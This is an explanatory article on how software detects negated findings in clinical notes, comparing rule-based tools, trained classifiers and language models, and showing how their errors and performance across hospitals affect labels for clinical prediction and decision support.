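# Negation errors in clinical notes and their effect on AI decision support

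## What is a negated finding, and why must decision-support software recognise it?

A negated finding is a symptom, sign, disease or test result that a clinician records as absent in a patient's notes, as in "no evidence of pneumonia" or "denies chest pain". Hospitals and researchers process such notes with software, either to advise clinicians about individual patients or to build training data for prediction models. The software may record a disease the clinician ruled out if it misses the "no" in front of the name, or omit one the clinician reported if it detects a negation where there is none.

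Here is a short invented note from an emergency department:

> Cough for three days. Denies chest pain. Possible pneumonia on chest X-ray. Mother had breast cancer.

A program that searches this note for keywords will find cough, chest pain, pneumonia and breast cancer, and will list all four as the patient's. Only the cough is listed correctly. The patient reported no chest pain, pneumonia is suspected but not confirmed, and the patient's mother had the breast cancer.

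A keyword search ignores assertion status, which is whether the note presents a finding as present, absent, possible, hypothetical, past or belonging to someone else. Projects that mark up notes by hand use slightly different lists of statuses. *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus*, which covers Chinese medical records, uses present, absent, possible and "not associated with the patient", which would apply to a brother's diabetes. A note nearly always needs a word to signal that a finding is absent. Present findings often have no such marker, as *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* points out for French notes, so an unmarked finding counts as present by default. A program that overlooks "denies" in "denies chest pain" therefore records chest pain as present, and its output doesn't show the error.

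### Why programs read notes at all

An electronic health record holds structured data, such as codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and measurements, alongside free text written by clinicians. Codes are far easier to count, but clinicians have good reasons to write sentences. *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records*, a review of 67 studies by Ford, Carroll and colleagues (2016), describes these reasons. Finding the right code takes time, the list may contain nothing that fits, and a code leaves little room for doubt, so a suspected disease can be recorded as a confirmed one.

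Developers of clinical prediction models need the contents of those sentences more than anyone else. These models use a patient's record to estimate the chance that the patient has or will develop a condition. To fit a model to past patients, developers need features (the model's inputs, such as age or a cough) and a label (the outcome or diagnosis the model should learn to predict) for each patient, and notes can supply both. Decision support software gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient, such as an allergy alert, a reminder to monitor a chronic disease, or a risk score from a prediction model. US law excludes some of this software from the definition of a medical device. One condition, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software is meant to let clinicians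 review the basis of a recommendation for themselves.

Codes alone often miss information that developers need. Ford and colleagues found that algorithms using only codes identified a median of 62% of true cases, against 78% for algorithms that added information from text. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* (Jiang-Kells, Brandreth and colleagues, 2025) reports that an audit at University College London Hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic found only 62% of inpatients' diagnoses on their structured problem lists. Symptoms are coded even less completely. In *Using large language models to identify prediagnostic clinical features of ovarian cancer*, Funston, Park and colleagues (2026) examined 136 women's records from the year before their diagnosis. Codes showed abdominal distension or bloating in 10% of the women, while a language model reading the notes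 found it in 52%, so developers who want to use bloating as a feature have to get it from the text.

Some records have no structured field for certain information. *Decoding Complications*, a paper on stroke registries, counted 16,359 adverse events other than deaths and found 54% of them only in free text, mostly because the registries had no field for that kind of event.

Funston and colleagues also repeat the popular figure that about 80% of the information in medical records is unstructured. This figure deserves less trust than it gets, because Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025) trace it to business data in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*. They also provide a more useful measurement, based on 1.8 million patients of Dutch general practitioners. After excluding concepts with a modifier such as a negation, they found that only 13% of the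 concepts extracted from the text had a similar code anywhere in the same patient's record.

Where codes do exist, they can be wrong. Hospitals assign many of them for billing. As a result, according to Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, institutions code differently, secondary diagnoses go missing, and codes often lag behind treatment. Cheng, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracies of Training Labels and Machine Learning Models*, cite error rates for diagnosis codes between 17.1% and 76.9%. In *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes*, reviewers checked 400 patients by hand and found 39 with a code for a suicide attempt or self-harm that their notes did not support, and only 2 whose notes supported such a code but who did not have one.

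Notes are not always a better source than codes, though. In *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, codes alone identified eosinophilic oesophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet, with an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy, defined below) of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for a language model that read the notes, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. *Can dental EHR data support a learning health system?* found that coded and written diagnoses each matched the experts' judgement only about half the time. How much the notes add depends on the condition and on local record-keeping habits.

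Experts take a long time to read notes and assign labels. Cheng and colleagues needed several weeks of discussion to agree on which of 100 documents described delirium. Developers who need labels for many thousands of patients therefore use a labeller, a program that reads notes or reports and assigns the labels.

### From a sentence to a decision

Between the clinician's sentence and a decision about a patient lie five steps.

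1. A program finds the term, here "chest pain", and links it to an entry in a medical vocabulary.
2. A negation detector judges from the surrounding words whether the clinician denied the finding. Other components may judge whether it is past, merely suspected or a relative's.
3. A rule or a statistical model combines all the mentions, often from many notes that disagree, into one label or feature for the patient.
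4. Developers train a prediction model on the results, or a hospital runs an existing model on them.
5. The software shows its output to a clinician, who acts on it or does not.

Researchers have often skipped the second step. Of the 67 studies that Ford and colleagues reviewed, published between 2000 and 2015, 16 extracted information by keyword search without accounting for negation or context. At the third step, four studies accepted a single code or keyword as proof of a case, while 29 combined the text with codes, laboratory results or medication.

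MiADE, the system that Jiang-Kells and colleagues built for the London hospital, follows a shorter version of this process, without a prediction model. It finds diagnoses in a note and classes each as confirmed, negated or suspected. Lookup tables then convert the result, so that a negated "fever" becomes the coded concept "apyrexia", and the system drops negated findings that have no such counterpart. At this hospital it also ignores running prose and keeps only what appears under a recognised heading, because clinicians preferred to avoid large numbers of irrelevant suggestions. The clinician then accepts or rejects each item before it enters the record. Jiang-Kells and colleagues regard that check as necessary for safe use in clinical decisions. Few projects that draw labels from large archives can include it because, as Ford and colleagues observe, most studies have too many records for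 people to review.

### Missed negations and false negations

A negation detector can make a missed negation, recording a finding as present when the clinician denied it, or a false negation, recording a present finding as absent. In *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) tested an early detector called NegEx on 1,235 findings that physicians had already judged. The counts below are calculated from their published totals and percentages.

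| | Physicians judged the finding absent | Physicians did not judge it absent |
|---|---|---|
| **NegEx marked it as negated** | 267 correct negations | 49 false negations |
| **NegEx did not mark it as negated** | 76 missed negations | 843 correctly left alone |

The right-hand column combines 728 findings that the physicians called present with 164 that they called ambiguous, so some of the 49 false negations may involve ambiguous findings.

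Whether an error is a false positive or a false negative depends on whether one is counting negations or findings. A missed negation is a false negative for the detector, which is meant to flag negations, but a false positive for the finding, because the record now contains a chest pain that the patient never had. A false negation, where the detector flags a negation that isn't there, is a false positive for the detector and a false negative for the finding. Anyone comparing a paper on detectors with a paper on patient labels has to check whether each paper's figures count negations or findings.

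The usual measures of accuracy can be calculated from this table. Precision is the share of the detector's negations that are correct, 267 of 316, or 84.5%. Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of real negations that the detector finds, 267 of 343, or 77.8%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), which is 81.0%. Specificity is the share of the other findings that the detector correctly leaves unmarked, 843 of 892, or 94.5%. When the terms are applied to patients, sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test or label marks as positive, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it marks as negative.

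Prevalence normally means the share of patients who have a condition. The equivalent in the table is the share of findings that are negated, which is 343 of 1,235, or 28%. That share reflects the design of the test, because Chapman and colleagues chose half of the sentences for containing a phrase from NegEx's list.

By the table's counts, a program without a negation detector would have recorded all 1,235 findings as present, including the 343 that the physicians judged absent. With NegEx, it would have recorded 919 as present, of which the physicians judged 76 (8%) absent.

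### How often clinicians negate

Published estimates of how often medical terms are negated range from 4% to 83%. In Erasmus Medical Center's anonymised Dutch Clinical Corpus, annotators marked 1,748 of 12,419 medical terms as negated, or 14%. Wu, Miller and colleagues (*Negation's Not Solved*, 2014) found shares between 4.2% and 21.2% in four English corpora. The common claim that clinicians negate half or more of what they mention comes from Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (*Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, 2001), who ran NegEx over 42,160 reports dictated in Pittsburgh in July 2000. NegEx marked between 39% and 83% of clinical observations as absent, depending on the type of report, with the highest shares in radiology.

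Much of this spread comes from differences in what each study counted. The Pittsburgh study counted only clinical observations such as symptoms and diseases. In SHARP, one of the four English corpora, annotators also marked drugs, procedures and body parts, and clinicians rarely have reason to negate a body part. In its training portion, annotators marked 317 of 603 signs and symptoms as negated (53%), but only 18 of 4,216 anatomical sites (0.4%). (The published column headings appear to be swapped; the totals show which corpus is which.) Leaving out the anatomical sites raises the negated share in that portion from 8.7% to 14%.

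Rules and sources also differ. "Afebrile", meaning without fever, counts as an absent finding in one of the four corpora but not in the other three, whose annotators looked for a separate negating word. Another of the four mixes clinical notes with encyclopaedia articles and questions that physicians had asked. A program produced the Pittsburgh figures, while annotators produced the Dutch and English ones. Physicians who checked a sample of the program's output agreed with 791 of the 813 negations in it, but Chapman and colleagues did not measure how many negations the program missed, so the true shares may be higher still.

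Other counts also show how common negation is. Cohen, Goss and colleagues (2017), in *Translational Morphosyntax*, found 111 explicit negating words per 10,000 words in intensive-care notes and 31 in biomedical journal articles. *Next generation phenotyping using narrative reports* lists 18.7 million terms in a data warehouse for rare diseases, of which 5.2 million (28%) were negated.

Clinicians record absent findings because they reach a diagnosis partly by ruling out alternatives. Radiologists also list them to assure the referring physician that they looked. These entries, known as pertinent negatives, are common for the conditions that a prediction model is likely to target. In the Pittsburgh reports, NegEx marked 75% of the mentions of pneumonia as absent, 85% of those of chest pain and 98% of those of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so a keyword search for pneumothorax would have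 been wrong about 49 times in 50.

A detector's precision also falls when negation is less frequent. If NegEx kept the sensitivity and specificity in the table above, its precision would fall from 84% to about 70% at the Dutch rate of 14%, and to about 38% at 4.2%, the rate in the test portion of SHARP. At the SHARP rate, most of the findings it marked as negated would be ones that the clinician had not denied.

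## How does software decide that a finding is negated?

To decide whether a marked finding is negated, a detector has to recognise a trigger (the words that signal negation) and work out the trigger's scope (the stretch of text to which those words apply). Van Es, Reteig and colleagues (2023), in *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts*, use this sentence to show why scope matters:

> No signs of infection, but pneumonia persists.

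The correct output is that infection is absent and pneumonia is present. (Pneumonia is usually an infection, but the example only illustrates grammar.) A detector that applies "no signs of" to everything after it will mark both as absent.

### Trigger lists

NegEx uses lists of phrases. The first version had three, according to *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* (Skeppstedt, 2011). Forward triggers, such as "no signs of", negate a finding that comes after them. Backward triggers, such as "unlikely", negate a finding that comes before them. Pseudo-triggers, such as "not certain if", resemble triggers but do not negate anything. This version marked a finding as negated if it was within six words of a forward or backward trigger.

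In the example, "pneumonia" is the third word after "no signs of", so the first version of NegEx would have wrongly negated it. The second version added a list of conjunctions that end a trigger's scope early.

Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, extended NegEx to recognise findings that are past, hypothetical or someone else's. They also replaced the six-word limit with a scope that runs to the end of the sentence. For forward triggers, ConText handles negation like this:

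1. Treat every marked finding as present.
2. Go to the first trigger in the sentence.
3. If the trigger is part of a pseudo-trigger, such as "not only" or "no increase", skip it and go to the next one.
4. Otherwise, set the scope from the trigger to the end of the sentence.
5. If a termination word such as "but", "however" or "although" falls within the scope, end the scope just before it.
6. Mark every finding within the scope as negated, then go to the next trigger.

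For a backward trigger such as "was ruled out", ConText works from the trigger towards the start of the sentence and does not check for pseudo-triggers.

In the example, ConText finds "no signs of" and sets the scope to "infection, but pneumonia persists". The word "but" shortens the scope to "infection", which ConText marks as negated. Pneumonia keeps the default status of "present".

The 2007 version had 125 negation triggers, 16 pseudo-triggers and 8 termination words for negation. Skeppstedt notes that just three phrases, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted for 82% of NegEx's correct negations in its original test.

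Chapman and colleagues tested ConText on 1,620 findings in 90 emergency department reports. ConText found 750 of the 773 negated findings and wrongly marked 23 others as negated, so its precision and recall were both 97%, far above NegEx's results on discharge summaries. ConText's longer scope may explain some of the improvement, but the test was also easier. It covered only 55 conditions, and another program had already handled some negations, for example by converting "afebrile" to an absent fever.

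A scope that runs to the end of the sentence works badly when the writer leaves out full stops. Afzal, Pons and colleagues (2014) found this in *ContextD*, when they adapted ConText to Dutch. They shortened the scope to six words in entries by general practitioners (GPs) and ten in specialists' letters, made commas and semicolons end the scope in GP entries, and wrote rules for the minus sign that Dutch GPs put after an absent symptom. After these and other adjustments, F1 scores for the four types of record rose from 0.70–0.79 with translated triggers alone to 0.87–0.93.

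### Rules that use grammar

Counting words ignores grammar, so it can negate the wrong term. In "he required no operative intervention for his pseudocyst", NegEx negates the pseudocyst (a fluid-filled sac, here in the pancreas), although "no" applies to the intervention. Some detectors therefore use a dependency parser, a program that links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. In "no signs of infection", the parser links "no" to "signs", and "infection" to "signs" through "of".

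Mehrabi, Krishnan and colleagues added such a parser to NegEx in *DEEPEN* (2015). DEEPEN rechecks only the findings that NegEx has negated. It starts with the word that the trigger modifies ("signs"), then adds the words that depend on it ("of") and the words that depend on those ("infection"). If the finding is in this chain, it stays negated. Otherwise, DEEPEN changes it back to present. Extra rules cover constructions such as "without" and "and".

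In the example, infection is in the chain and stays negated. DEEPEN never examines pneumonia, because NegEx has already stopped at "but". DEEPEN can therefore remove false negations but cannot recover a negation that NegEx missed. It produced fewer false negations than NegEx at both institutions where Mehrabi and colleagues tested it. At one of them, the Mayo Clinic, it also changed so many correct negations back to present that its F1 score fell below NegEx's. Many of these errors came from long lists. In one sentence that began with "no" and listed five symptoms, DEEPEN marked all five as present.

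*NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017), designed for radiology reports, handles lists better. It starts at the finding and compares its grammatical links with a set of hand-written patterns. One pattern matches any finding that depends on "evidence" through "of", if "no" also depends on "evidence". An equivalent pattern for "signs" would negate infection in the example but not pneumonia, which is the subject of "persists".

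The advantage shows in a phrase such as "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion". The early version of NegEx does not negate the effusion because it is too far from "clear". NegBio's parser links every item in the list directly to "clear", so the pattern matches the effusion however long the list is. ConText would also negate the effusion, but only by negating everything up to the end of the sentence. Peng and colleagues show the drawback of negating too much with a patient who was "not terribly cooperative" and was "difficult to keep focused". The version of NegEx they tested applied "not" to both descriptions, while NegBio applied it only to the first.

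On a public set of radiology reports, NegBio had higher precision than NegEx (96.1% versus 70.6%) but lower recall (95.7% versus 98.7%). On a set of general clinical texts, the two had almost equal F1 scores of 93.3% and 93.1%, but that set came from the NegEx project. Grammar-based rules also depend on the parser, and NegBio's parser performed poorly on the long phrases without verbs that radiologists often write.

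### Classifiers trained on annotated notes

People who write rules have to anticipate the phrases clinicians will use. A trained classifier instead learns from notes in which annotators have marked each finding as negated or not.

MedCAT, an open-source toolkit for extracting medical concepts from notes, includes a classifier of this kind. It is a biLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads a sequence in both directions and carries information from earlier words to later ones. It works in five steps:

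1. Replace the finding with a placeholder, such as "[disease]".
2. Take the 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the left of the finding and the 10 to the right.
3. Convert each token into a list of numbers that reflects how writers typically use it.
4. Run the network over these numbers, forwards and backwards.
5. Convert the result into a probability, and call the finding negated if the probability is above 0.5.

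The example contains two findings, so the classifier processes it twice, once as "No signs of [disease], but pneumonia persists" and once as "No signs of infection, but [disease] persists". The placeholder lets the network learn that "no signs of [disease]" is a negation without seeing an example for every disease. The network has no built-in rule for "but", so it has to learn from the annotated notes that a finding after "but" is usually outside the negation.

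Developers choose the window by studying their notes. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Negation Detection* that 95% of the relevant words in a set of English notes lay within 9 tokens before the finding and 15 after it, so they used that window for their biLSTM.

RoBERTa is a transformer, a newer type of network that relates each word in a passage to all the others. This makes it easier to connect a finding to a distant trigger than in a biLSTM, where neighbouring words have more influence. Developers first train a transformer to fill in hidden words in a very large collection of ordinary text. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of annotated notes. In the example, a fine-tuned model should give the tokens of "infection" a high probability of negation and those of "pneumonia" a low one.

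Van Es and colleagues fine-tuned several such models, mainly RobBERT, which was trained largely on Dutch public media. They found no consistent difference between versions of RobBERT, including one trained further on Dutch medical guidelines and journals.

### The Dutch comparison

Van Es and colleagues compared rules based on ConText, MedCAT's biLSTM and RobBERT on the Dutch Clinical Corpus. Afzal and colleagues had built this corpus, in which two annotators marked each medical term as negated or not and an expert settled disagreements. Van Es and colleagues removed records that were mostly unannotated, which left 5,365 records containing 12,419 terms.

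They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which they divided the data into ten parts, trained each classifier on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. They also tried a majority vote, which accepted the answer that at least two of the three methods gave.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1, all records | F1, GP entries | F1, radiology reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
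| Rules | 0.825 | 0.892 | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.932 |
| biLSTM | 0.926 | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.889 | 0.933 |
| RobBERT | 0.951 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.961 |
| Majority vote | 0.948 | 0.924 | 0.936 | 0.908 | 0.960 |

Van Es and colleagues report a best F1 score of 0.95, with the biLSTM about 0.03 lower and the rules about 0.08 lower. The rules did worst on the GP entries, which have the least structure, but matched the biLSTM on the more structured radiology reports.

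Combining the three methods by majority vote did not help, because the two weaker ones outvoted RobBERT more often when it was right than when it was wrong. But 1,687 of the 1,748 negations were found by at least one method, so a different way of combining the methods might help.

The comparison probably makes rules look weaker than they are. Van Es and colleagues mostly used translated triggers and left out the adjustments that Afzal and colleagues had made for each type of record. With those adjustments, the rules had scored 0.03 to 0.05 below RobBERT on every type. The two studies tested on different portions of the corpus, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that around half of the gap came from a lack of tuning. Tuning also requires annotated data, and Afzal and colleagues used half of their annotated corpus for it.

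RobBERT may have come close to the best score possible on this corpus. Van Es and colleagues point out that the annotators' agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.90 to 0.94. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it is not directly comparable with an F1 score. RobBERT's 85 false negations and 109 missed negations give a kappa of about 0.94 against the reference standard, so it agreed with the final labels about as well as the annotators had agreed with each other. Van Es and colleagues also judged 28 of its 194 errors to be mistakes by the annotators. A detector could still score somewhat higher than the annotators' agreement, because an expert had settled their disagreements.

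The Dutch results and results on English notes suggest that trained classifiers are better, but *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024) argues that there is no clear evidence that statistical methods outperform ConText. For absent findings in i2b2, a widely used set of annotated English hospital notes, Kocaman and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.897 for NegEx and 0.972 for a fine-tuned transformer. Their own configurable rules reached 0.929, so better rules closed part of the gap here too.

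The Dutch study appeared in January 2023 and did not test prompted language models, which van Es and colleagues suggested for future work.

### Language models

A large language model can detect negation without training for the task. Kocaman and colleagues gave GPT-4o a text, a target finding and a list of six assertion statuses (present, absent, possible, hypothetical, conditional, or associated with someone else), each with a one-line definition, and told it to choose one. For the example sentence, a user would send the text twice, once with "infection" as the target (the right answer is "absent") and once with "pneumonia" (the right answer is "present").

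In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead told the model to return a radiology report without its negated statements or any speculation that did not point to an abnormal finding. From the example, the model should delete "No signs of infection" and keep the part about pneumonia. A second program then lined up the result with the original, discarded any words the model had added, and treated the remaining keywords as present.

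Developers can also fine-tune a language model. Kocaman and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. The model did better when they gave it two sentences on each side of the finding instead of the whole document, and when they renamed the status "present" to "confirmed". Its F1 score for absent findings was 0.975, only slightly above the much smaller transformer's 0.972.

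Prompted models have since come close to trained classifiers. In Weng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.3 Chat, with ten examples in its prompt, scored 0.974, about 0.01 below transformers trained on thousands of human-labelled reports.

### Transparency, cost and annotated data

Rules are the easiest method to inspect. Software can show a clinician which trigger phrase negated a finding, and a developer can correct an error by adding a phrase to a list. But new phrases can cause new errors. Afzal and colleagues left out the Dutch phrase for "is gone" because it would have produced too many false negations.

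A biLSTM or a fine-tuned transformer outputs only a probability, which van Es and colleagues say needs calibration before clinical use. A language model can generate reasons for its answer, and Weng and colleagues had theirs list the trigger words and a justification for each deletion. But the model generates that justification as more text, so it may not describe what produced the answer.

Rules also take the least computing time. Kocaman and colleagues, who work for a company that sells several of these detectors, timed detection on 100 rows of text. On an ordinary processor, NegEx took 1 second, their biLSTM 3 seconds and a fine-tuned transformer 5 seconds. The fine-tuned Llama model took 294 seconds on a specialised graphics processor. A hospital can avoid buying such hardware by paying for a hosted model. Weng and colleagues paid about $0.018 per report for GPT-5.3 Chat. At that rate,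 a million reports would cost about $18,000.

Trained classifiers need the most annotation. The best transformers in Weng and colleagues' study, with F1 scores of 0.982 to 0.985, were trained on 4,200 reports labelled by hand. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers trained transformers on labels produced by language models, a technique called distillation. Their F1 scores were about 0.04 lower than those of transformers trained on human labels when the training set was small and about 0.02 lower when it was large. The researchers estimated that labelling with GPT-5.3 Chat costs less than labelling by hand at any expert wage above $1.50 an hour. Even a method that needs no training data needs some annotated notes to measure how often it is wrong.

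Trigger lists remain in use. *ClinicalBench* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about hospital records that uses 31 triggers for absent findings, each with its own confidence range. It reports an F1 score of 0.970 for absent findings, based on a sample of 189 mentions. That score is probably too high, because the sample had similar numbers of mentions that the system had called present and absent, although present ones are far more common in the notes. The sample therefore contains too few missed negations, which are among the mentions called present.

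Other projects combine methods. In *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* (2026), a transformer finds medical terms in Japanese records, whether or not they are negated, and the software then removes the negated ones using a list of 23 patterns. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* (2026) describes a system that uses both medspaCy, a current implementation of ConText, and a transformer trained to classify assertion status.

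## Which negations are misread, and why does accuracy fall in a new hospital?

Most negations in clinical notes begin with one of a few common words. Weng, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, marked the negative statements in 6,000 radiology reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. Of the 16,374 statements that used an ordinary negating word, 95% began with "no", "without", "not" or "none". Detectors have these words on their lists or learn them quickly. They make mistakes when it is unclear what the word applies to, or when the clinician uses shorthand, a symbol or a hedge.

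The table below lists the main errors.

| Error | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope too long | "no abnormality earache and deaf" | False negation of earache |
| Scope too short | "Negative for" before a long list of symptoms | Missed negation of the later symptoms |
| Negation of a different term | "No improvement of the tumor" | False negation of the tumour |
| Unlisted trigger | "argues against" | Missed negation |
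| Minus sign for "absent" | "fever -" | Missed negation |
| Missing space | "1.No evidence of tumor" | Missed negation |
| Negation inside a word | "tumour-free" | Missed negation |
| Double negation | "cannot exclude increasing pleural effusions" | False negation |
| Speculation | "There is no clear" before a symptom | Either, depending on the annotators' rules |

The most detailed counts come from the Dutch comparison of rules, a biLSTM and RobBERT, in which the researchers sorted the errors of all three detectors into ten categories. The counts are approximate because a single reviewer categorized each detector's errors. On errors that several detectors shared, the reviewers agreed only moderately on the category (kappa 0.48). Some apparent differences between the detectors may therefore come from differences between the reviewers.

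### What does the "no" apply to?

Scope errors made up 41% of the Dutch rules' false negations. That is roughly 140 errors, since the published precision and recall imply about 330 false negations. In 32 of the scope errors, the rules lacked a termination word, which marks where a negation ends. Adding one such word, the Dutch "wel" (roughly "but"), would have prevented 18 errors, or 5% of all false negations.

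Other scope errors are harder to prevent because clinicians leave out the punctuation that would end the scope. The earache in the table comes from a GP's entry that moves from the lungs to the ears without a comma or full stop. The biLSTM applied the "no" in "no abnormality" to the earache as well, although the patient had one.

The biLSTM also missed negations, and scope was one of the largest categories of these errors, typically where one trigger negated a whole list or many words separated the trigger from the finding.

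A detector can also set the scope correctly and still misjudge what the clinician denied. In "No improvement of the tumor", the tumour is within the scope of "no", but the radiologist is denying the improvement. All three Dutch detectors often made this mistake. Developers can add pseudo-triggers such as "no relationship with" to a set of rules, but they have to anticipate each phrase.

### Triggers that the detector does not recognise

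Most of the negations that the Dutch rules missed used triggers that were not on their list of nearly 400 patterns. Variants of "negative", such as "neg", accounted for 18 missed negations, "not preceded by" for 8 and "argues against" for 5.

The minus sign often caused both the rules and RobBERT to miss negations. RobBERT's tokeniser, which splits text into the pieces that the model reads, did not reliably separate the sign from the word before it. In the Taiwanese reports, Weng and colleagues found that symbols and abbreviations made up 14% of the negative statements. Some radiologists used plus and minus signs in the same phrase, as in "(−) fatty liver and (+) portal vein thrombosis", so a detector has to work out which finding each sign belongs to.

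Recent models still have trouble with negations written as symbols. In their 2026 study of language models as annotators, Weng and colleagues found that a transformer recognised 97% of symbolic negations when trained on human labels, but only 66% when trained on labels from GPT-5.3 Chat. The version trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels still recognised 99% of negations written as ordinary sentences.

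A missing space can keep a detector from recognising even a familiar trigger. In "1.No evidence of tumor", NegEx treated "1.No" as one unknown word. Unrecognised triggers of this kind caused 21 of NegEx's 87 errors on the Taiwanese test reports after the researchers had adjusted its rules. In a Dutch note containing "administered(no redness)", the bracket joined "no" to the previous word, and the detector recorded redness as present. RobBERT's output also sometimes changed with the capitalisation of the trigger.

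When the negation is inside a word, there may be no separate trigger. A program that recognises "tumour" in "tumour-free" will record a tumour unless it also processes the ending "-free". A program that searches for the word "fever" will miss "afebrile" and so will not record that fever is absent. Such words are more common in some notes than in others. They made up 0.7% of the negative statements in the Taiwanese radiology reports. In i2b2, the annotated English hospital notes, Wu and colleagues counted 299 single-word negations among 3,609 negated findings (8.3%), and 124 of the 299 were "afebrile".

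### Failures in radiology reports

NegBio, the grammar-based detector for radiology reports, adds some errors of its own. Peng and colleagues grouped its errors into three types:

- **Unrecognised findings.** NegBio relies on another program to find medical terms. On one set of reports, that program failed to recognise 30% of nodules correctly, so NegBio could not judge them properly.
- **Phrases without verbs.** The parser misread fragments such as "no typical findings of pulmonary edema", so the patterns did not match.
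- **Double negation.** NegBio had no rules for phrases such as "cannot exclude", in which two negative words leave the finding possible. It therefore discarded findings that it should have kept.

The Taiwanese test gives an idea of how much the other programs in the chain matter. NegBio still made 177 errors there after local adjustment. The largest identified group, 58 errors, came from missing or misplaced medical terms. Another 49 came from symbols and 21 from how the software split text into words.

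### Speculation that is neither yes nor no

Some errors depend on what the annotators counted as correct. The Dutch annotators had only two labels, negated and not negated. Neither fits well when a phrase such as "there is no clear" precedes a symptom, because the clinician has found no sign of the symptom but has not ruled it out. Whether that counts as negation may depend on how conclusive the test was, which is not clear from the sentence. Speculation, ambiguous wording and annotator mistakes together accounted for 20–25% of each Dutch detector's errors.

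With only two labels, annotators also usually mark doubtful findings as "not negated", because they need explicit evidence to mark a finding as negated. Software that treats every "not negated" finding as present will then record suspected diseases as confirmed.

Weng and colleagues classified speculation differently because they wanted to alert clinicians to important findings. They kept speculation that might point to a real abnormality and grouped the rest with the negations. Phrases with nearly the same wording could therefore need opposite labels. They treated "acute infarct cannot be ruled out" as a possible finding, but grouped a liver tumour that "cannot be excluded by noncontrast CT" with the negations because the radiologist was only describing the limits of the scan.

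Sometimes the meaning of a statement depends on another sentence. A radiologist may report no evidence of a large infarct and then suggest an MRI "to exclude hyperacute infarct if indicated". Only the first sentence shows that the suggestion is a precaution, and NegEx and NegBio cannot use it because they read one sentence at a time. Speculative statements caused 37 of NegEx's 87 errors in this test, the largest group. These errors reflect a mismatch between NegEx and the hospital's purpose more than an inability to detect plain negation.

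Handling uncertainty can improve results considerably. When Peng and colleagues turned off NegBio's rules for uncertain findings, its F1 score for present findings fell by a relative 7.4% on one set of radiology reports and 2.5% on another.

### Why fixing one error can cause another

A rule that catches more missed negations often creates false ones. A developer might handle the minus signs in Dutch GP entries by negating any word followed by a hyphen. This would catch "fever -", but it would also negate "infection" in "infection-induced disease". Requiring a space before the sign would protect compound words but miss negations from GPs who leave the space out.

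Scope involves the same trade-off. A shorter scope helps avoid wrongly marking later findings as negated, but it misses negated findings at the end of long lists. The Dutch researchers expect that reducing one kind of error will increase the other by a comparable amount, so developers have to choose a balance for each set of notes and each use. With a trained classifier, they can adjust this balance by changing the probability threshold for labeling a finding as negated.

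A detector that makes better use of context can reduce both kinds of error. On the Dutch corpus, RobBERT made 85 false negations and missed 109 real ones, compared with about 330 and 190 for the rules. The rules more often removed a finding that the patient had, while RobBERT and the biLSTM more often added one that the clinician had denied. A hospital that replaces rules with a classifier may therefore see fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them may be false diagnoses.

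### The same detector on different notes

Local habits shape many of these errors, so a detector that works well on one set of notes can do badly on another. Wu and colleagues measured this in 2014 with four annotated English corpora. They tested unmodified NegEx and their own trained classifier, which used nearby words, known triggers and grammatical links. Annotators had already marked the findings for both systems, so errors in identifying medical terms did not affect the results.

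The corpora were:

- **NegEx test set:** sentences selected by hand from 120 Pittsburgh reports of six types.
- **SHARP:** radiology notes about arterial disease from the Mayo Clinic and breast cancer notes from Group Health, a health system in Seattle.
- **i2b2:** mostly discharge summaries, from three US institutions.
- **MiPACQ:** Mayo Clinic notes mixed with encyclopaedia articles and physicians' questions.

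The table gives F1 scores for negated findings.

| Method | NegEx test set | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx rules, unmodified | 0.953 | 0.623 | 0.821 | 0.713 |
| Classifier trained on the other three corpora | 0.699 | 0.790 | 0.839 | 0.691 |
| Best classifier trained only on outside data | 0.954 | 0.790 | 0.839 | 0.719 |
| Classifier trained on the same corpus | no valid test | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.736 |

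NegEx scored 0.953 on its own project's test set but only 0.623 on SHARP. Training a classifier on outside data raised the SHARP score to 0.790 at best, while training on SHARP's own notes raised it to 0.935. Local data also helped substantially on i2b2. On MiPACQ it made little difference, and even the locally trained classifier reached only 0.736.

Some of the drop on SHARP comes from its smaller share of negated findings (4% in the test portion, against 21% in the NegEx test set), which lowers precision. Assuming NegEx had equal precision and recall on its own test set, the same error rates on SHARP would have lowered its F1 score to about 0.85, which would explain roughly 10 of the 33 points. This estimate is rough because SHARP's test portion had only 48 negated findings, so a handful of errors could change the score by several points.

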